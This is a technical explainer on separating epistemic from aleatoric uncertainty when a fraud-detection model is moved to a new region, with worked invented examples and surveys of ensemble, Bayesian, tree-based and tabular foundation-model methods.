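# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when a machine-learning model is moved to another region

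## The two kinds of uncertainty and the ways regions differ

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually by giving each case a probability. Engineers build one by fitting it to past cases whose outcomes they know. A bank might fit one to old card payments and use it to give each new payment a probability of fraud. The bank can still be uncertain about a payment for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because outcomes vary among payments that look alike. Out of a hundred payments of the same amount, at the same kind of shop and the same hour, ten may be fraudulent, and nothing on record separates them from the other ninety. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the bank does not know this share, because it has seen only a handful of such payments or has seen them only in a different population.

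A bank with plenty of data from one country often doesn't need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction starts to matter when the bank moves the model from its home region (the population that supplied the training data) to a new region, because a lot of home data can make a model very precise about the wrong population. In an invented example, a bank trains a card-fraud model in country A, where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, and wants to use it in country B, where 0.5% are.

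### Two merchants with the same fraud rate

Let x be everything the bank records about a payment and y the outcome, with 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. The probability of y given x, written p(y|x), is the share of payments with outcome y among all payments in a population that have features x. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about y that would remain, given x, even if the bank knew p(y|x) exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p(y|x). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, makes the same distinction, under which someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty for that x, even if several outcomes remained possible.

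Suppose the invented bank has to score payments to three types of merchant in country B. Its records from country A contain 20 payments to phone resellers, 2 of them fraudulent, and 20,000 payments to gift-card shops, 2,000 of them fraudulent. They contain no wallet top-ups, which are common in country B.

| Merchant type (invented) | Frauds / payments in A | Fraud rate | Variance of one outcome | Standard error of the rate |
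|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone resellers | 2 / 20 | 10% | 0.09 | 6.7 percentage points |
| Gift-card shops | 2,000 / 20,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Wallet top-ups | 0 / 0 | none | unknown | undefined |

If p is the fraud rate, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures how unpredictable the next payment is for someone who takes the rate as given. It is the same for phone resellers and gift-card shops. The standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for n payments, represents epistemic uncertainty, because it measures how far the observed rate is likely to lie from the true one. A 95% confidence interval (Wilson's, which works for small counts) runs from about 3% to 30% for phone resellers and from 9.6% to 10.4% for gift-card shops. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann,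 Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that a shrinking error bar of this sort concerns the estimate of a rate, while the randomness of each event stays as large as before. This corrects people who sometimes count the error bar as aleatoric because it has to do with random samples.

In practice, the difference affects totals. In the next 1,000 payments at gift-card shops, the bank should expect about 100 frauds, give or take 10, because chance deviations in single payments mostly cancel. In 1,000 payments at phone resellers, it should also expect about 100, but give or take 68. If the true rate there is 20%, every payment's score is too low, and the errors add up. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) stress the same effect in structures in their engineering paper *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an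 analyst who misses this will get the risk of the whole system wrong.

Even the 0.09 for phone resellers may be off, because it depends on an estimated rate. At a true rate of 3% the variance would be 0.03, and at 30% it would be 0.21. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers describe its randomness from limited records, so their description of the aleatoric uncertainty is itself epistemically uncertain.

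A's data give no rate for wallet top-ups, so there is nothing to put an error bar on. The model will still produce a number for each top-up by extending the pattern it fitted to other payments. That number may look like the others, but it can't be checked against A's data.

A score of 10% alone therefore doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) illustrate this with a coin in their survey, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to a person who has to decide immediately and finally. It does matter to anyone who can postpone the decision,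 refuse to make it or find out more. A fraud department can do all three by asking the cardholder for extra verification or passing the payment to an investigator.

### Where the terms came from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which refers to the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). The distinction is far older than machine learning. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, probability theory distinguished variability from lack of information from the beginning, but the later dominance of single probability distributions obscured the distinction. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. The uncertainty about whether he was inside was mainly epistemic, because it concerned a fact the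 planners did not know, while the uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was mainly aleatoric.

Engineers who assess the reliability of structures developed the modern, pragmatic distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. The classification therefore depends on the modeller's options as well as on the world.

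Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to deep learning, citing the 2009 paper. They trained neural networks to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph, or to name the object it belonged to, and to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. In the distance task, going from a quarter of the training set to all of it cut the average epistemic variance from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.506 to 0.485. When they gave the network trained on the full set indoor scenes from another collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed about the same.

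This is the pattern the definitions predict, but the object-naming task fits it less well. When a network trained on road scenes was tested on indoor scenes, its epistemic variance rose roughly ninefold. Its aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Quadrupling the number of road scenes in training lowered epistemic variance on road scenes but raised it slightly on indoor ones.

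The 2021 survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman set out the vocabulary that much later work uses. Their example of pure ignorance is the Swahili word *kichwa*. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may find "head" and "tail" as equally likely as the two sides of a coin, but a dictionary settles which meaning is right. In everyday machine-learning usage, "epistemic uncertainty" often means something narrower. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, notes that the term usually refers to uncertainty in the model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

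Someone who moves a model to another region needs a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources. First, two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Second, a different sample of the same size would also have produced a different model. Third, the family of models may be unable to represent the true p(y|x), however much data there is. Fourth, the true p(y|x) may differ between the region where engineers trained the model and the region where they use it. Only the fourth source requires a change of region, and more data from the original region cannot remove it.

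### "Irreducible" depends on what the bank records

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. Suppose the invented bank starts to record the device behind each payment, and this splits the gift-card payments into two groups. A tenth come from devices with a fraud rate of 91%, and the rest from devices with a rate of 1%. The overall rate is still 10%, since 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10. The variance of a single outcome is now 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 0.082 in the risky group and 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.010 in the safe one, a weighted average of about 0.017. Recording the device has removed about four fifths of the original variance of 0.09, although the customers and criminals have not changed.

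Adding the feature also leaves less data for estimating each rate, which matters for phone resellers. If the same split applies there, only two of the 20 payments fall in the risky group, and a rate near 91% estimated from two payments has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data. Gift-card shops have 2,000 payments in the risky group, so the standard error is only 0.6 points and the bank has ample data to use the feature.

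*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world." Haußmann and colleagues would make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory leaves no hidden detail to record. Card fraud has no such limit, because the person making the payment usually knows whether it is fraudulent.

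### How country B can differ from country A

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The main kinds differ in which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes. Any of them could produce the rise in the fraud rate from 0.1% in region A to 0.5% in region B.

The rise could be pure covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose gift-card shops take 0.5% of payments in A and 4.5% in B, one in ten gift-card payments is fraudulent in both countries, and the fraud rate for all other payments is 0.05% in both. The overall fraud rate is then 0.1% in A and 0.5% in B. A model that had the right probability for every payment in A would also have the right probability for every payment in B. But a model's estimates can be less reliable in B if the new mix includes more payments of kinds that were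 rare in the data from A. If shoppers in B often buy from phone resellers, the standard error of 6.7 points, which affected few payments in A, applies to a large share of payments in B.

The rise could equally be label shift. In the notation of *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Fraudsters and honest customers in B would each buy the same things in the same way as their counterparts in A, but five times as many payments per thousand would be fraudulent. Every score would then be wrong, because the odds of fraud would rise by a factor of about 5 for every kind of payment. A payment with a 10% risk of fraud in A would have a risk of about 36% in B.

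Concept shift means that the same input has a different probability of the outcome in the new region. Strictly by this definition, label shift is a special case, in which a single factor corrects every prediction. Other concept shifts can't be corrected this way. For example, small late-night payments at petrol stations might be ordinary in A, while criminals in B use them to test stolen cards.

Concept shift often comes from something the bank fails to record. In the device example, suppose the fraud rates in B are still 91% for risky devices and 1% for safe ones, but risky devices make 30% of gift-card payments there instead of 10%. If the bank records the device, it sees covariate shift and its model stays correct. If it doesn't, it sees concept shift, because the fraud rate for an apparently identical payment rises from 10% to 28%. The kind of shift therefore depends on the features,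 as the kind of uncertainty does. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a study of tabular data, says that a method must account for missing variables of this sort and warns that under such a shift the home data may offer little insight into the new region.

This is also where a tight error bar misleads most. The 0.2-point error bar for gift-card shops applies only to region A. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same observation about coins, where a run of tosses gives a good interval for the coin's bias, but the interval is of little use once someone swaps the coin.

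Finally, the home data may contain no cases of a kind that occurs in the new region. Overlap is the degree to which kinds of case found in the new region also occur in the home data, and wallet top-ups have none. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that more data would not solve this problem, because a conditional probability has a definite value only where the population has cases. For a kind of payment that never occurs in A, any value of p(y|x) is consistent with everything true of A, so no data could show how far B departs from A on such payments. Their remedy is to pair each new case with nearby home cases and compare the outcomes. This gives a measurable quantity, but its relevance to fraud depends on whether "nearby" is defined in a useful way, such as whether a wallet top-up counts as close to a gift card or to a phone bill.

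### Fraud labels and three ways to score a model

All of this assumes that the bank knows which payments were fraudulent, but it learns this late and only in part. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written at the travel site Booking.com, describes two sources of labels. Fraud investigators record verdicts on suspicious cases, and outside parties, such as credit card issuers, report fraud that the company missed. Many reports reach the bank as chargebacks, which are card payments reversed after a dispute. These often arrive weeks after the purchase, and until then a stolen-card payment looks like any other.

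Tax and colleagues also point to a gap in the data that the company creates itself. When its system automatically blocks a payment, no cardholder disputes it, and no one finds out whether the block was right. The invented bank's first weeks in B will therefore look free of fraud, and the labels it does collect will come mostly from payments its old model classified as safe. The recorded fraud rate also depends on reporting habits. If only half the victims in B dispute a payment, the recorded rate is half the true one, and a change in reporting can be mistaken for a change in fraud.

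Once labels exist, people judge a fraud model with three measures that respond differently to a move. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Pure label shift does not change AUC, because AUC does not depend on how many fraudulent and legitimate payments there are.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on those numbers. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, and the curve plots precision against recall as the bank moves its threshold. Suppose a detector flags 80% of frauds and 1% of legitimate payments in both countries. Among a million payments in A, it catches 800 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. In B it catches 4,000 frauds and raises 9,950 false alarms,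 a precision of about 29%. Precision is higher in B only because fraud is more common there. Even a model that scored payments at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.005 in B and 0.001 in A, so comparing the raw AUPRC of two countries can easily mislead.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a tenth of the payments it scores at 10% should be fraudulent. AUC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing either metric. Under the label shift described above, the model would keep its AUC in B, but 36% of the payments scored at 10% would be fraudulent. Tax and colleagues report the same problem in practice, where engineers calibrate a model on held-out data and a quickly changing fraud rate can make the calibration wrong for the latest payments. Weighing the cost of a lost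 sale against the cost of a fraud requires calibrated probabilities or a threshold tuned directly on costs.

### What each diagnosis recommends

If the uncertainty is aleatoric, data on more payments of the same kind will not reduce it. The bank can look for a better feature, as it did with the device. If it finds none, it has to accept that one gift-card payment in ten is a fraud it cannot identify, and choose a rule whose mistakes it can tolerate, such as a lower limit on the amount.

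If the bank has too little data from its home region, A, it should collect more. Increasing the sample from 20 payments at phone resellers to about 225 would reduce the standard error to 2 percentage points, assuming the true rate is near 10%. These data are easy to get because A keeps producing them, but they are useful in B only to the extent that phone resellers there attract the same kinds of customers and thieves.

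The bank needs data from region B for wallet top-ups, and also for gift-card shops if the mix of devices has changed. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) puts this kind of ignorance in a separate category because it shrinks only with data from somewhere else, and proves by construction that home data can fail to reduce it at any sample size. Haußmann and colleagues also hold that more data from the original domain will not fix a domain shift, and name new data, recalibration or expert knowledge as the usual remedies.

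Data from B are slow to gather because fraud is rare even there. Ten thousand labelled payments would contain about 50 frauds, enough to estimate the overall fraud rate with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points but too few to learn much about most merchant types. The bank would learn more by labelling payments whose risk it cannot estimate from A's data. It would need to let some of the suspicious ones through or pay investigators to examine them, because a payment it blocks automatically will never produce a chargeback to show that it was fraudulent.

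## Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty from a trained model

A fraud model normally gives each payment a single probability, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To separate them, the bank needs to know how much that probability could have varied if training had produced a different model, for example by using other payments. Researchers describe this variation with a second-order distribution, a distribution over the probabilities a model might assign.

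Suppose the bank starts from a prior (a distribution representing its beliefs before it sees any data) under which every fraud rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Country A's data contain 20 phone-reseller payments, 2 of them fraudulent. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these payments into a posterior, here a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 19. Its mean is 13.6% and its standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points. For gift-card shops, with 20,000 payments, the same prior barely changes the earlier estimates. Wallet top-ups never occur in A's data, so their posterior is the same as the prior, with a mean of 50%. A prior centred on 0.1% would have given a mean of 0.1%, with just as little evidence behind it.

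To score a payment, the bank takes the mean of this distribution. As in the coin example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the mean alone does not show the epistemic uncertainty, so the bank has to keep the distribution or a sample from it. A real fraud model has many features and no such simple formula. The sample usually consists of several versions of the model, and the spread of their predictions is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

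### The entropy split and the variance split

Suppose M models score the same payment. Let p_m be the probability of fraud from model m, and p̄ the average of the M probabilities. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.693 nats, when p is 0.5. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, give the entropy split for an ensemble, which for two outcomes is

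H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I,

where Σ means adding up over the M models. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' own entropies is the aleatoric estimate, because it measures how unpredictable the outcome would be for someone who took one of the models as the truth. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. It is the average amount by which the entropy would fall if someone found out which model was right, and it is the epistemic estimate.

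The variance split has the same structure. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use it for single outcomes, and for an ensemble it becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)².

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the variance of the outcome under each model, averaged over the models. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance of the models' probabilities.

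In an invented example, five models each estimate a probability for two payments. All five give the first payment a probability of 0.30. The total entropy is then H(0.30) = 0.611 nats, and each model's own entropy is also 0.611, so the mutual information I is zero. The total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, all of it aleatoric. The models give the second payment five very different probabilities, which also average 0.30.

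| Model | Score p | Entropy H(p), nats | p(1 − p) | (p − 0.30)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.0196 | 0.0784 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.0475 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.691 | 0.2491 | 0.0529 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.363 | 0.1132 | 0.0968 |

The total entropy is again 0.611 nats, but only 0.363 is aleatoric, and the other 0.248 is epistemic. The variance of 0.21 splits into 0.113 aleatoric and 0.097 epistemic. A bank that looked only at the average score would treat the two payments alike.

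Neither split includes the distance between the average score and the true probability. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive the entropy split from a measure of expected loss and find a third term, the bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probability. If the true probability for the first payment were 0.10, the bias would be 0.154 nats, but the epistemic estimate would still be zero.

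### What each method varies

The methods differ mainly in how they produce the spread of probabilities, and this determines which kinds of ignorance they can detect. In the table, M is the number of models or repeated scorings.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | The model's parameters, weighted by their fit to the data and the prior | The data, the prior and the family of models | Small if only the last layer varies, very large for a faithful sample |
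| Deep ensemble | The random starting point and the order of the data | The data and the family of models | M times the training, storage and scoring |
| Dropout sampling | Which units of one network are switched off during scoring | The trained parameters | One training run, M scorings |
| Bootstrap ensemble | The rows that each model trains on, and usually the random seed | The pool of recorded payments | M times; nothing extra for a random forest |
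| Boosted-tree ensemble | Random subsets of rows or added noise during training | The pool of recorded payments | M times, or about the same with one truncated model |
| Evidential network | Nothing; one network outputs a second-order distribution | The data and the trained parameters | About the same |
| Direct error prediction | Nothing; a second model estimates the first one's error | The first model | A second model and labelled payments kept out of training |

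None of these methods varies the region. If the bank has only A's payments, every spread in the table shows how results could have varied with data from A. A later section examines the evidence on whether the spread still widens on payments typical of country B.

### Posteriors, ensembles and dropout in neural networks

A neural network's Bayesian posterior covers every weight, and nobody can compute it exactly except in very small cases. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, typically a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to train. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible weights, drawing the plausible ones more often. It approximates the posterior more accurately, but it takes a lot of computation and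 is sensitive to its settings. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of an already trained network. Applying it to the last layer alone takes little computation but ignores any uncertainty about how the earlier layers represent a payment.

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation also tend to describe only one mode, meaning one region of weights that fits the data well. Large networks have many such regions, and weights from different regions can give different predictions for unusual payments, so a posterior confined to one region is too narrow.

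A deep ensemble can reach several modes. The bank trains the same network M times from different random starting points, usually on the same data, and averages the scores. Five networks are common, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. They call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have repeatedly outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks of accuracy, calibration and spotting unusual inputs. They add that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

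Despite this record, the ensemble may miss some epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that a deep ensemble measures only the variation between training runs, since every network trains on the same data. In the invented bank, all five networks train on the same 20 phone-reseller payments, 2 of which are frauds. Their estimates of the fraud rate can all be near 10% and barely differ, although the standard error of the rate is 6.7 percentage points.

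Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could draw as many new datasets as they liked. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a reference built from 20 fresh datasets and ten training runs on each. The ensemble's spread reflected the variation between training runs but was smaller than the total variation in the reference. The other methods they tried also underestimated the total, and they advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This result is compatible with the benchmarks, because an ensemble can rank payments usefully by uncertainty and still understate how uncertain each one is.

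Several versions need less compute because the members share weights. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member only a few small vectors that rescale a common set of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that its members compute nearly the same function, so they behave more like one model than like an ensemble. A team using one of these versions should check that the members disagree on some payments before it treats their agreement as a sign of low epistemic uncertainty.

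Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If the bank leaves dropout on during scoring and scores each payment M times, the scores vary, and the bank can put them into either split. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for models of pulse signals, describes the usual hypothesis that this method samples a single mode, and notes that the result depends on settings such as the dropout rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% will usually increase the spread, although the bank's knowledge of fraud hasn't changed. The bank can't conclude much from the absolute numbers until it has compared them with real errors.

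Grünefeld and colleagues avoid repeated scoring. They measure how much the predicted probability p changes when the parameters change slightly, and take the squared length of this gradient as the epistemic estimate and p(1 − p) as the aleatoric one. On small artificial problems, the rank correlation between their epistemic estimates and those from Markov chain Monte Carlo ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The method assumes that every parameter is equally uncertain, which suits its intended use on large language models whose training data are unavailable. For a small fraud model, this assumption can be badly wrong. If a model had one parameter per merchant type and predicted a 10% rate for both phone resellers and gift-card shops, the two would get the same epistemic estimate, although the variance of the estimated rate is a thousand times larger for phone resellers.

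### Forests and boosted trees

Models made of decision trees often predict better than neural networks on tabular data such as payment records. A decision tree sorts payments into groups, called leaves, by a series of tests on their features, and gives every payment in a leaf the same score.

A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the recorded payments and is as large as the original set. Some payments appear several times and others not at all, which imitates the effect of having collected different data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) measures epistemic uncertainty as mutual information. The trees are already separate models, so the bank can measure their spread without training any more. But the size of the leaves affects how the uncertainty is divided between the two kinds. If the trees grow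 until every leaf contains only frauds or only legitimate payments, each tree scores every payment 0 or 1, so its predictions have zero entropy. When 30% of the trees then score a payment 1, the entire 0.611 nats of uncertainty is counted as epistemic, even if the payment belongs to a type whose fraud rate is known to be 30%. Using larger leaves, or an ensemble of whole forests, avoids this.

The bootstrap captures some of the sampling error that a deep ensemble misses. About 12% of bootstrap samples from the phone-reseller payments will contain neither fraud, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is 0.12, and a model trained on one of these will have no evidence of fraud at phone resellers. However, the bootstrap can only resample what the bank has recorded. Suppose A's data contain 200 payments to ticket agencies and none was fraudulent. The fraud rate for ticket agencies will then be zero in every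 bootstrap sample, even though 200 payments without fraud are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 1.5%, which is 15 times the average in A. Jiménez and colleagues note more generally that the bootstrap depends on the cases in the dataset, and in their experiments it too underestimated the total variation.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Single trees therefore can't serve as separate models. Malinin and colleagues compare three ways to build an ensemble of boosted models:

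- The bank can train M models with different random seeds, each tree using a random subset of the payments. This is easy, but there is no guarantee that the spread matches a Bayesian posterior. Each model still draws on the same pool over its hundreds of trees, so the spread probably understates sampling error.
- It can add random noise to the training signal and shrink the model slightly at each step. With the right settings and enough steps, the resulting models are samples from a posterior. The cost is again M times that of one model.
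- It can train one such noisy model and use shortened versions of it as the ensemble. With 1,000 trees, the bank might discard the first 500 steps and keep the model as it stood after every 50th step from then on, which gives about ten members. Scoring takes about as long as for a single model because the program only has to store partial sums along the way. The members resemble one another more than independent models do.

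All three are available in CatBoost, an open-source boosting library. Malinin and colleagues found that the ensembles helped detect anomalous inputs but did little to improve the estimate of total uncertainty. A fraud team that already uses boosted trees can use the third method to estimate epistemic uncertainty with little extra computation, but its predicted probabilities are unlikely to improve much.

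### Evidential networks and error prediction

An evidential network outputs the second-order distribution directly, so one scoring run produces both the probability and its uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a beta distribution whose two parameters represent the evidence for and against fraud. Parameters of 3 and 7 give a mean of 0.30 and an epistemic variance of 0.019, while parameters of 300 and 700 give the same mean but a variance of 0.0002.

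Each payment has only one outcome. Both beta distributions predict fraud with a probability of 0.30, so they fit that outcome equally well, whether the payment is fraudulent or legitimate. The choice between them therefore depends on something other than the labels, often the regulariser, a penalty that engineers add to the training objective. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses showing that the penalty largely controls these epistemic estimates, which are then meaningful only relative to one another. The basic version can also be overconfident about cases far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two remedies. Prior networks are trained on examples from outside the home data, which helps only if those examples resemble the cases the network is later used on. Posterior networks estimate how common each kind of case was in training.

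Direct error prediction trains a second model to predict the first model's loss from the features, using labelled payments that the bank kept out of training. Epistemic uncertainty is the expected loss minus the loss that would remain if the model predicted the true probability. Unlike disagreement between models, this measure can detect an error that all the models share, because it compares the scores with real outcomes.

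It needs many labels, though. Suppose the model gives gift-card payments a score of 5% when the true rate is 10%. Its expected log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) is 0.346 nats, and would be 0.325 even if the model gave the true rate. The second model therefore has to detect an excess of only 0.021 nats among very noisy losses, and the bank still needs a separate estimate of the 0.325. If the held-out payments come from A, the second model has also been fitted to the errors made in A.

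### Tabular foundation models

Since 2022, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which make predictions for a new table without being trained on it. The best-known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. The user gives it labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and it returns a probability distribution for the new row's outcome. Its designers trained it to approximate the answer that Bayes' rule would give if the new table came from the same process as the artificial ones.

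This answer is an average over a posterior that TabPFN never displays. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, therefore stress that it contains only the total uncertainty. They recover the split from the way the prediction changes as the context grows. The program adds the n labelled rows one at a time, records each change Δ_k in the predicted probability after row k, and calculates

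V = (1/n) Σ k²Δ_k².

The epistemic variance is V/n. For a simple running fraud rate, payment k changes the estimate by 1/k times the difference between the outcome and the previous estimate. Multiplying the squared change by k² cancels the 1/k factor, so V is close to p(1 − p), where p is the fraud rate, and V/n is the square of the ordinary standard error. The formula applies the same reasoning to a model that has no explicit rate.

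This method requires n scoring runs for one payment. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues note in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) that the computation for a run grows with the square of the number of labelled rows. The n runs therefore take about n/3 times as much computation as one run on the full context, or roughly 3,300 times as much for 10,000 rows. It is also not fully established that the theory holds for TabPFN. Fortini and colleagues report that the resulting intervals came close to their intended coverage as the context grew, but they checked their mathematical conditions on a small network trained on coin flips, and earlier tests had found that TabPFN violates stronger conditions of the same type. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) presents an alternative that needs less computation. It derives a set of plausible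 probabilities from TabPFN's raw scores alone and uses the size of this set to choose which cases to label.

TabPFN's estimates also depend on which labelled examples it is given as context. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, gave it 20 different random contexts of 100 labelled mutations each and used it to estimate whether one mutation makes a protein more stable. Six of the 20 estimates were positive and 14 negative. Shi and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap overstated this variation and that subsampling understated it. Their method adds random noise to the recorded outcomes, reruns the model, and widens the interval by the largest resulting change to allow for bias. On seven real tasks with small contexts, intervals without this margin contained the reference value 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the task. Intervals with the margin contained it 97% to 100% of the time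 but were about twice as wide as ideal ones.

Older methods remain competitive on small tables. Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes, a classical Bayesian method for fitting smooth functions, on numerical predictions. The Gaussian process did better on one test function with 100 training rows, with an interval score of 0.11 against TabPFN's 2.46 (lower is better). TabPFN did better on another with 400 rows, scoring 0.50 against 1.59. The result depends on how well each method's built-in assumptions suit the problem, and none of these test functions resembles card fraud. A random context of 10,000 payments from A would contain only about ten frauds. The bank could add more frauds to the context, but it would then have to correct the predicted probabilities for the inflated fraud rate.

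### What rare fraud does to the numbers

Most payments in either country have a tiny probability of fraud, which makes both kinds of uncertainty look small. The entropy of a payment is 0.008 nats at A's average fraud rate of 0.1%, and 0.031 nats at B's rate of 0.5%. The scale of the probabilities also changes the split between the two kinds. Dividing the five scores in the worked example by 100 gives scores from 0.02% to 0.8%, with an average of 0.3%. The highest score is still 40 times the lowest, but the epistemic share of the variance falls from 46% to 0.3%, and that of the entropy from 41% to 8%.

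The two splits can rank payments in opposite orders, for example this payment and one that five models score at 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%.

| Invented payment | Epistemic variance | Mutual information, nats | Gap between highest and lowest log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0.02% to 0.8% | 0.00001 | 0.0017 | 3.7 |
| Scores from 28% to 32% | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |

The second payment is about 20 times more uncertain under the variance split, although the models nearly agree on it. The first payment is more uncertain under the entropy split and also in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where the difference between two small probabilities depends mainly on their ratio. Malinin and colleagues warn that variance measures for numerical predictions change with the scale of the predictions, and the same problem occurs here with probabilities.

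The right measure depends on what the bank wants to know. For a decision about one payment, the difference between a 0.02% and a 0.8% chance of fraud may be too small to matter, but over a million such payments it is the difference between 200 frauds and 8,000. A bank that sends its investigators only the payments with the highest epistemic variance will mostly send them payments with high scores, and may never check a common type of payment whose estimated fraud rate is low but uncertain.

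Rebalancing the training data also distorts the scores. If the bank trains on all frauds but only one in a hundred legitimate payments, the odds of fraud rise a hundredfold, and a payment with a true risk of 0.3% gets a score of about 23%. The bank has to adjust each model's score to reflect the real fraud rate before it computes either split.

### Wrong and late labels

Every method so far treats the recorded label as the outcome. Suppose that all payments from a certain group of hijacked devices in A are fraudulent, but 30% of the chargebacks haven't arrived when the bank trains its models, so the recorded fraud rate is 70%. All five models will score such payments near 0.70, because they share the same labels, and the split will give 0.611 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. There is actually no aleatoric uncertainty, because every one of these payments is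 fraudulent. The bank doesn't know the true probability yet, but could find out by waiting a few weeks for the remaining chargebacks. Training on more payments with equally recent labels would only make the models more certain of 70%.

Unreported fraud can also make the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty too low. If half the fraud at gift-card shops goes unreported, the recorded rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the estimate falls from 0.325 to 0.199 nats.

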